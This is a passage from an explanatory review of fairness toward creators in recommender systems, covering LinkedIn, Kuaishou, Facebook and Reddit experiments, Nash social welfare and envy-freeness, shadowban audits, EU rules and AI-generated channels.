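In the model, members who visited monthly were more sensitive than those who visited daily or weekly, and people who had contributed nothing in the past four weeks were more sensitive than regular contributors. But these patterns come from past records and may not be causal. For example, someone with a new job gets more congratulations and also has more to post about. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of unobserved influences, so the live test is better evidence than the model.

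The experiment used ego clusters to test the effect on creators. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the new term had no effect.

| Measure | 2018 term, compared with no creator term | 2019 term, compared with the 2018 term |
|---|---|---|
| Creators retained from one week to the next | +5.26% (p = 0.02) | +3.5% (p = 0.19) |
| Public contributors who got a response | not reported | +4.9% (p = 0.03) |
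| Likes, shares and comments in the mobile feed | +4.99% (p = 0.01) | no clear change |
| Likes, shares and comments in the desktop feed | no clear change | +9.72% (p = 0.03) |
| Reshares | no clear change | +12.04% (p = 0.04) |

The evidence is stronger for the simpler 2018 term, which brought back about 5% more creators, than for personal curves, whose further gain could easily be chance. The 2019 results for other measures are less convincing than they look, because when a test tracks many measures, some will have p below 0.05 by chance. It is also hard to see why the new term would affect desktop users but not mobile users.

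Viewers didn't seem to be worse off. LinkedIn tuned the 2018 term until an ordinary viewer test showed no harm. With one setting of the 2019 term, 0.47% more members liked, shared or commented on something in their feeds, though Tu and colleagues caution that these gains are small. Part of the reason may be that the new term favors posts likely to get a reaction, which the viewer's side of the score already rewarded.

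Saint-Jacques and colleagues report a separate ego-cluster test that raised the profile of members with little feedback and lowered that of members with a lot. The egos were 0.3% more likely to post and 1% more likely to like other people's posts (p = 0.09 for both). They conclude that moving feedback from members with a lot to members with little can be worthwhile, because the recipients gain more than the others lose. The effects are small and uncertain, so this conclusion is tentative.

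These experiments are now history. They describe a feed of seven or eight years ago, and LinkedIn may rank posts quite differently today.

### Kuaishou's search for the right viewers

A more recent test comes from Kuaishou. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DualRec, which runs on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, 10 million creators and 4 million uploads a day. DualRec looks for 200 users who would like a new video, whereas an ordinary recommender looks for videos to show a given user.

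Only 49% of the users first chosen opened the app the next day, so Kuaishou added a model that predicts who will visit, which raised the figure to 82%. Kuaishou also limited each user to ten assigned videos, because without a limit the system assigned more than 10,000 videos to some users and none to many others.

DualRec gets 2% of all exposure. It gives more weight to predicted likes and comments than to watch time, because creators can see likes and comments but not how long each person watched. The latest version also divides a user's score by how often that user reacts to videos, so users who react often count for less.

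To test DualRec, Kuaishou isolated groups of creators with a proportional share of users. Over 21 days, the daily number of creators who uploaded rose gradually to 2.9% above the comparison group. Over five successive versions, the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views rose by about 26% in total. DualRec shows a video to only 200 people, so the other views came from the ordinary recommender, which picked up the video after its first audience responded. Users were no less active and watched no less, although Kuaishou doesn't publish the figures.

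The comparison group's feed already favored new videos with few views, much as FairRec does, so the gain suggests that who sees a creator's work matters as well as how many people do. Saito and Joachims gave this as their reason for counting impact instead of exposure. But the paper doesn't report how much exposure the older rules gave new videos, so some of the gain may have come from more exposure.

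### How output changes with attention

If the value of attention were additive, 500 likes would be worth ten times as much to a creator as 50. Several field studies have measured how creators behave after receiving attention, which is the closest thing to a direct test of this.

Srinivasan's *Paying Attention* (2023) studied two billion posts on Reddit, a discussion site where most people are anonymous and posting is unpaid. He compared people whose post had just gone viral (received at least 21 upvotes) with people whose post was randomly chosen from those that hadn't. He also followed 9,000 creators on TikTok. In a separate Reddit experiment, he used about a thousand bot accounts to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen people's posts and tracked 90,000 posters for a week.

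*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Facebook that showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Boosting so few producers keeps interference small, because even if the extra likes all came from other producers, each of the other 98% would lose only about 0.5% of their likes.

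| Study | Extra attention | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 experiment by Eckles and colleagues, as Srinivasan reports it | 10% more feedback | 0.7% more posts |
| Facebook, Lada and colleagues | 26% more likes, 9% more comments | 0.19% more posts |
| Reddit experiment, Srinivasan | three added comments | 15% more posts over a week |
| Reddit records, Srinivasan | at least 21 upvotes on one post | 183% more posts a day for a month |
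| TikTok records, Srinivasan | a viral video | 190% more videos a day for a month |

A likely reason for the large differences between platforms is that the Reddit posters started with little attention, while the Facebook producers already had followers who reacted to them. The Reddit posters also posted only about once a month at first, and going viral raised that to about three times a month.

Creators' output is strongly concave in the attention they receive. On Reddit, a post with 21 upvotes raised later output about as much as one with more than 500. On LinkedIn, Tu and colleagues found that each further reaction added less to the chance of posting again. The Reddit data can't show whether output rises smoothly below 21 upvotes or jumps at some point, because Srinivasan groups all posts below that level together and finds no increase for the group. The three-comment experiment suggests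 that the rise begins early. Six comments had no effect on average, but that doesn't show diminishing returns, because readers downvoted those comments more and accused the accounts of being bots more often.

None of these studies found a step like the payment minimums of YouTube or TikTok, but none was designed to look for one. Most participants earned nothing from posting. A professional's income can keep rising with views even if enthusiasm levels off after a few dozen likes. Creators also have limited time and ideas, so one who doesn't post more after 500 likes than after 21 may still be happier with 500.

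Diminishing returns affect how much a platform gains by moving attention, even where they leave envy-freeness intact. NSW's logarithm is concave, but going from 21 upvotes to 531 still adds slightly more to it than going from 1 to 21. If the goal is more posting, the Reddit data imply that nearly all the benefit comes from the increase from 1 to 21, so NSW would give too much exposure to creators who already have an audience.

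Creators also differ a lot in how they respond to extra attention. Mummalaneni and colleagues boosted the posts of some of 4.9 million Twitter users for two weeks and followed everyone for two more. One extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the site over those two weeks. Most users barely changed their behavior, but the most responsive 1% spent more than two extra minutes, about 19 times the median. At Facebook, producers the model put in a "high" group posted 1.5% more after the boost and those in the "low" group 0.11% more, with wide margins of error.

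The people who respond most to feedback are not necessarily those with the smallest audiences. On Twitter, they tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit less regularly. A platform that directs attention to wherever it produces the most activity, as Facebook did when it put its model into the feed, may therefore pass over creators who get hardly any attention. LinkedIn's 2018 term gave the most weight to creators with the least feedback, while its 2019 term based the weight on predicted response. Infrequent users at LinkedIn had both little feedback and high sensitivity to it, so the two terms tended to favor the same people, but this needn't be true on other platforms.

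Evidence from other sites is mixed. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, ran a field experiment on an image-sharing network. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite it as evidence that such recognition can increase later output, but they also cite two smaller forum experiments in which extra recognition from peers had no significant effect.

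### No live test of Nash social welfare or envy

None of these experiments ranked items by NSW or measured whether any creator would do better with another creator's exposure. A search found no published live test that did either, though platforms keep most of their tests private. The closest study of NSW, Tomita and Yokoyama's work on dating platforms, used recorded data.

The newest related test, a live counterpart to Kishimoto and colleagues' simulation, also has no fairness goal. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) compares recommendations that aim to keep users with ones that aim for the most matches, on the job platform Wantedly Visit in November and December 2025. Some users encountered both groups, so the paper adds an analysis of about 12,600 people who encountered only one. It also checks that companies were no more likely to leave.

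LinkedIn's 2018 test is the best available proxy for Nash social welfare (NSW) because its ranking term has the same structure. It supports the idea that shifting some attention to creators who get very little leads more of them to return, with no visible harm to viewers. Kuaishou's test supports choosing each item's audience by likely response, as NSW does.

But these results can't safely be extrapolated to the full NSW rule, because both platforms made small changes. LinkedIn aimed to move 8% of the top creators' feedback, and Kuaishou reserved 2% of exposure. NSW can move far more, and in De Pasquale and colleagues' small market it would halve the most popular creator's exposure. Viewers who don't notice a few unfamiliar videos might well notice if half the places in their feed went to less relevant ones.

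A platform could test for envy live by exchanging two creators' places in a random 1% of lists and comparing the plays, followers or sales each one got there with what they got in their own places. This would capture spillovers between neighboring items and errors in predicted relevance, which the standard envy score misses. It wouldn't capture the effects of payment minimums or of a following that takes a year to build.

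## Observed harms and creators' own accounts

The live experiments measured whether creators post more when they get more attention, but not whether they earn enough, can count on keeping an audience, or find out when a platform demotes them. The evidence on these harms comes from platforms' figures, outside audits and creators' reports. It is strongest for hidden demotion, which researchers have tested with careful statistics, and weakest for income, where the figures below come from YouTube.

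### Too little exposure to earn from

YouTube says it has paid $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies over four years, or about $25 billion a year. If the more than 3 million creators in its payment program shared all the money equally, each would get about $8,300 a year. That is not enough to live on in a rich country, though many creators also earn money from sponsors or their own products.

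YouTube also reports that the number of EU channels earning five figures or more grew by over 15% in a year. We can't tell from this how many channels there are, or whether the share earning this much rose or fell. Five figures can also mean as little as 10,000, which is a side income in much of the EU. In a survey of nearly 10,000 UK creators, YouTube (2025) found that only 7% felt supported in getting capital or business loans, so many would probably struggle to borrow money to get through a bad year.

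Dividing exposure fairly doesn't solve the problem of low earnings. Suppose a platform has a billion impressions a month and ten million equally good creators. An even split gives each creator 100 impressions. No creator envies another, each gets as much exposure as under a random ranking, and the product of impacts is as large as possible. If a thousand impressions earn $5, each creator makes 50 cents a month.

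Envy-freeness compares creators with each other, so it sets no minimum income. Dominance over uniform ranking does set a minimum, but it is a share of total exposure that shrinks as the catalogue grows. If the number of creators doubles from ten million to twenty million and the audience stays the same, each creator's minimum halves to 50 impressions. An established creator can lose half their exposure while the platform still passes both tests.

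Nash social welfare can improve on an exposure floor when users' tastes differ. If a random user has a 1% chance of playing a song and a well-chosen user has a 20% chance, good targeting raises the expected number of plays per 100 impressions from 1 to 20. But 20 plays a month would still earn a creator almost nothing.

In NSW's defense, no rule can create attention. In this example, creators earn a total of $5 million a month from the platform. If a living costs $2,000 a month, at most 2,500 of the ten million creators could make one under any division of impressions. Under NSW, none of them does. Supporting 2,500 creators would require an absolute minimum, like the one De Pasquale and colleagues use to keep a niche creator, and somebody would have to decide which creators get it.

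### Concentration on a few creators

Recommenders tend to show people what is already popular. Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, measured how much of an item's exposure this tendency explains. They trained three standard recommenders on two public datasets, one from Last.fm with 24,631 listeners and 6,584 songs and one from MovieLens with 6,040 users and 3,953 films. For each item, they calculated the share of users whose top ten recommendations included it. They then trained another model to predict that share from a few facts about the item, such as its popularity, its age and how often it appears in the histories of similar users.

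The predictions explained between 83% and 93% of the differences in exposure. On Last.fm, one factor explained 60% to 70% of them. That factor was popularity for two of the recommenders, and for the other it was how many similar songs the listeners had already played. The year of release, the energy of a song and whether it had vocals made almost no difference.

Varasteh and Burke conclude that low exposure may come from the structure of the data and not only from an item's quality, and that creators can't change most of the factors that matter. The recommenders learn only from who played what and never analyze the music, which makes the result for the songs' sound less surprising. Several of the predictors describe the users who were already getting the item, so they partly measure the outcome itself. Popularity doesn't have this problem, and it was the most important factor for one of the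 recommenders on both datasets.

Nash social welfare would reduce this kind of concentration, because a song's exposure doesn't change when popularity raises its predicted relevance by the same factor for every listener. Popularity within a group of similar listeners does affect exposure, but mostly by sending the song to that group.

Large gaps between creators can remain under these rules. On the Japanese dating service that Tomita and Yokoyama studied, matches stayed quite concentrated even after NSW had removed nearly all the envy. An envy-free allocation allows one creator to have far more impact than another if more people like their work. NSW also divides only the places that the recommender controls, so a star with a million subscribers keeps them, along with visitors from search and links on other sites.

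### Unstable reach

In late 2025 several YouTube creators complained that their older Shorts had suddenly stopped getting views. According to Net Influencer, Mario Joos, who advises YouTube creators, traced the change to mid-September. He wrote that YouTube had since favored Shorts from the past 28 to 30 days and cut back on older ones that had long done well. Tubefilter (2025) quotes a complaint that the change "pushes the creator to produce more instead of better." Search Engine Journal describes the result as a treadmill, on which creators have to keep publishing to keep earning.

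Suppose a creator has 60 old Shorts that each get 10,000 views a month, and publishes five new ones a month that do equally well, for a total of 650,000 monthly views. If the old videos stop getting views, the total falls to 50,000, and the creator would have to publish 65 Shorts a month to recover.

The evidence for the change itself is mostly creators' own view counts. These can show that views fell, but not why.

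YouTube has since begun testing a monthly bonus for creators who keep to a consistent upload schedule, with more money if their videos do well. Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026) describes the test as invite-only and running in six countries, including the US, Germany and Brazil. The bonus makes income steadier for creators who can keep up, but those who take a holiday or fall ill can lose it. It is plausible that unstable reach leads to overwork, but the evidence is indirect because none of these reports measures creators' health.

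The UK is considering rules that would give news from the BBC and other trusted broadcasters a more prominent place on YouTube and TikTok during major news events or emergencies. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) reports YouTube's warning that the rules could reduce creators' reach. YouTube has an obvious interest in saying so, and the effect would probably be small if the rules applied only during emergencies. If a law reserves some places for broadcasters, a platform using Nash social welfare can divide only the remaining exposure among creators.

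An item-level envy test would detect part of what the Shorts creators describe. If an old video and a new one are equally relevant to the same users, but the platform gives the new one ten times the exposure, the old one would gain from a swap. The test would miss the change if the platform's relevance predictions already favored new videos.

Envy-freeness compares creators with each other, not with their own past. If everyone's reach falls by half in March and recovers in May, the change creates no envy. Creators with small audiences also have unstable results even when the platform treats them alike. A musician who gets 100 impressions a month, each with a 5% chance of a play, averages five plays. In about one month in four, chance alone brings that down to three or fewer, at least 40% below average.

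Platforms could steady a creator's reach by setting exposure targets over time, as De Pasquale and colleagues' controller does. Nash social welfare does not include such targets by default.

### Hidden demotion

Creators call a hidden demotion a shadowban. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative 2022 US survey on how people who believed they had been shadowbanned found out. The most common sign was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). A drop in engagement is weak evidence of a shadowban, because a small creator can lose 40% of their plays by chance.

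Researchers can make a similar mistake on a larger scale. In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour from 67 political TikTok accounts on opposite sides of three issues: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. Pooling all 556,946 hourly observations, as earlier studies had pooled posts, made it look as though TikTok was giving one side less reach, with a probability below 10^−140 of seeing such a gap by chance.

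The gap disappeared when the researchers compared accounts instead of hourly observations. Checking two videos a hundred times each does not produce two hundred independent observations, because a video's views at 3 p.m. are almost the same as at 2 p.m. The researchers also assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist, and ran both tests thousands of times. The test that pooled hourly observations found a "significant" gap 95% of the time, while the test on accounts found one about 4% of the time, close to the rate expected by chance.

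The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and their median follower count was 3.6 times that of the pro-Israeli accounts. The study tracked the pro-Palestinian videos from their first hour, but typically tracked the pro-Israeli ones from several days after posting.

This is good evidence against a large, one-sided demotion of these accounts. But with 31 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel and Palestine, the study can't rule out a moderate gap between the two sides. It also couldn't detect a platform demoting individual creators on both sides.

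Platforms do demote some content, by their own account. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning*, a 2026 law paper, lists copyright strikes, click rates and viewing time among the factors that determine a video's visibility on YouTube. It treats deliberate reductions of this kind as comparable to shadowbanning. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor and notes that platforms usually reduce the visibility of borderline posts without notifying the author.

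The same paper describes an earlier study of Facebook comments. Commenters became less likely to post similar comments when Facebook removed one and told them, but not when it only filtered the comment from view. Removal is also a harsher penalty, so the notice may not explain the whole difference, but people can hardly respond to a penalty they don't know about.

In 2026 X published the code that affects a post's visibility in its main feed and began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their account and posts that might limit their reach. According to Social Media Today, the tool covers the past month and is open to a random group of eligible accounts that are at least a year old. Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026) reports that in September X expanded the tool to show restrictions it imposes to comply with local laws. The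 tool names the country that asked for the restriction, but Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) points out that the results are in a data format that is hard for ordinary users to read.

This is an improvement on guessing from view counts, but X published part of its ranking code in 2023 too, and then never updated it. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code brings clarity, because it is unclear how much X's AI model Grok influences the ranking. Creators can see from a label that X has restricted a post, but they can't see from the labels why an unlabeled post did badly.

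On October 1, 2026, YouTube announced that channels that mainly repost other people's videos without significant changes "will likely see less distribution" in the Shorts feed. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube gives no start date, no threshold for "mainly", and no screen where a channel can check its status. Instagram has a similar rule, but it discloses the 30-day period it reviews and shows accounts whether they are eligible for recommendation.

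If a platform penalizes a creator by halving all their relevance scores, plain NSW cancels the penalty, as it would a uniform error. To demote the creator, the platform would have to give them a smaller budget or remove them from some lists. An auditor with the original scores could then detect the penalty by testing for envy-freeness, because the creator would gain from swapping places with someone similar, though an auditor with only the adjusted scores might find nothing. The creator can't run the test because they can't see anyone else's exposure.

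Even a successful test would show only that a creator had less than a similar creator, not the reason, and it wouldn't give the creator a way to appeal. The law takes a different approach. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has two relevant duties:

- Article 27 requires online platforms to set out in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others.
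- Article 17 requires a platform to give the affected user specific reasons when it restricts a post, explicitly including demotion, because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20.

Neither duty changes how much exposure anybody gets, and both leave a gap where creators are most suspicious. If a post ranks low because the model predicts few clicks, the platform hasn't penalized it for breaking a rule, so Article 17 doesn't apply. YouTube's treatment of aggregators is harder to classify. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, reports that YouTube links the change to its spam policy, which suggests a penalty for breaking the terms. But YouTube calls it an update to its recommendation systems, which suggests an ordinary ranking decision. Aggregators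 in the EU would have a much stronger claim to an explanation if the change counted as a penalty.

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires marketplaces and similar services to explain the main factors in their rankings to the businesses that use them. It was written for people who sell goods or services to consumers through a platform, so it fits a hotel better than a YouTuber who earns money from advertising. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital rules, arguing that newer laws such as the DSA cover much of the same ground. The repeal needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

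Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?* objects that the EU's Digital Fairness Act defines influencers only as people who sell things, and so gives creators who report the news legal liability but no voice.

### Dilution by mass uploads

AI-generated channels are the most visible recent source of extra uploads. Net Influencer reports that Kapwing, a video-editing software company, looked at 15,000 YouTube channels and found 278 that consisted entirely of AI-generated videos. Together, those channels had more than 63 billion views.

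Kapwing found that 1.9% of the channels in its sample were entirely AI-generated, with an average of about 227 million views each. Their combined lifetime views equal less than eight hours of views on YouTube Shorts, which YouTube says gets more than 200 billion views a day. The count leaves out channels that mix AI videos with others, and any outside the sample. It shows that AI channels can attract large audiences, but nobody knows how many of those views would otherwise have gone to human creators.

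NSW by item rewards extra uploads like these, and NSW by creator rewards extra accounts.

Neither version of NSW distinguishes an original video from a repost, because the two are about equally relevant to each viewer. YouTube's October rule depends on who made the video, which relevance scores leave out.

Envy isn't always a legitimate complaint. Suppose ten channels are equally relevant to everyone, and two of them only repost other people's work. Nash social welfare by creator gives each channel 10% of the exposure. If the platform cuts the two aggregators' budgets to a fifth, each original channel gets 11.9% and each aggregator 2.4%. The aggregators now envy the original channels, but most people would say this is fine.

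The classifier that picks out aggregators will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one of the eight original channels, that channel's share falls from 11.9% to 2.6%, and its envy looks the same in the numbers as a real aggregator's. The channel needs an explanation and somebody to appeal to, but YouTube's announcement offers no way to check a channel's status.

### What creators call fair

Surveys and interviews suggest that providers care at least as much about how a platform treats them as about their share of exposure. YouTube surveyed 20,000 creators in all 27 EU countries in 2026. *YouTube shares insight into EU creator concerns* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists their five main concerns: government recognition, cooperation with traditional industries, training, studio space, and transparency about the recommendation algorithms that affect reach. YouTube ran the survey partly to influence regulators,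 which may be why four of the five concerns are for others to address, but the list still includes YouTube's own algorithms.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports interviews with a recruitment agency's staff, job seekers and client companies about what fairness meant to them, and sorts their answers into themes. Several job seekers said fairness meant getting feedback, including, in one person's words, "a decent reject." Another defined it as equal treatment of everyone who applies. One company thought its job should reach as many job seekers as possible, and another cared about what was best for the team.

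Envy-freeness partly captures equal treatment, but not the other answers from the interviews. Reaching as many people as possible is a demand for more exposure, and what is best for the team is closer to relevance. Feedback is unrelated to how a platform divides attention, so a job seeker could have an envy-free share of recruiters' attention and never hear back from any of them. The interviews cover only one agency, and job seekers have different interests from musicians, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

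Musicians seem to have similar concerns. Jaoua and colleagues cite earlier research on music artists' views of streaming platforms, which found a need for recommenders that are transparent and less biased toward popular music. Nash social welfare would help with popularity bias but not with transparency.

Varasteh and Burke argue that telling creators why they got little exposure is useful even if they can't do anything about it, because it gives them realistic expectations and replaces rumors with evidence. This is plausible, but they haven't yet tested their explanations on creators, and a new musician may not find it comforting to hear that their song isn't popular enough to recommend.

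### The case for removing needless gaps

Some gaps in exposure between creators benefit nobody, and a rule that removes them protects people even if it doesn't solve their other problems. It may therefore be wrong to judge these rules by whether they guarantee an income, a steady audience or an explanation, though their record so far looks poor by that standard.

In Singh and Joachims's example of six almost equally relevant job applicants, Nash social welfare would give all six the same exposure. Compared with sorting by relevance, this raises the attention the three women receive by 41% and lowers the value of employers' lists by less than 1%.

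Early luck produces similar gaps. In simulations by Jaoua and colleagues, giving creators an equal start narrowed these gaps and left users only slightly worse off. They argue that creators of similar quality should get similar engagement, and warn that equal visibility alone doesn't ensure this.

The protection this provides depends mostly on how much attention is available per claimant. With six applicants and a few hundred employers, an equal share might well get someone an interview, but with ten million creators and a billion impressions, it is 100 impressions each. Fair division is therefore more promising for job sites, hotel bookings and other markets with few items per user than for a video platform where anyone can upload.

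Some protection is better than none, even on a video platform. A musician who gets 100 well-chosen impressions instead of zero has a chance of being discovered, but won't earn a living from them. The table compares how each rule addresses each harm.

| Harm | Envy-freeness | NSW | Random-order floor | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure to earn from | No minimum | Can spread attention so thinly that nobody earns a living | Shrinks as the catalogue grows | An absolute minimum for chosen creators |
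| Concentration on a few creators | Equal exposure if users agree, large gaps in impact if they don't | Cancels popularity that raises all of an item's scores equally, but leaves existing followings alone | Helps only those at the very bottom | A direct penalty on inequality |
| Unstable reach | Catches unjustified boosts for new items, but not swings that affect everyone | Same, and small audiences still vary by chance | Applies to averages, not to any one month | Exposure targets over time |
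| Hidden demotion | Can reveal it to an auditor who has the original scores | Ignores a penalty on all of a creator's scores, but not a smaller budget or a filter | Catches only severe cases | Reasons and a right to complain, as in the DSA |
| Dilution by mass uploads | No help by item, some by creator | Worse by item, better by creator until people open extra accounts | Falls with every upload if counted by item | Identity checks and rules on original content |
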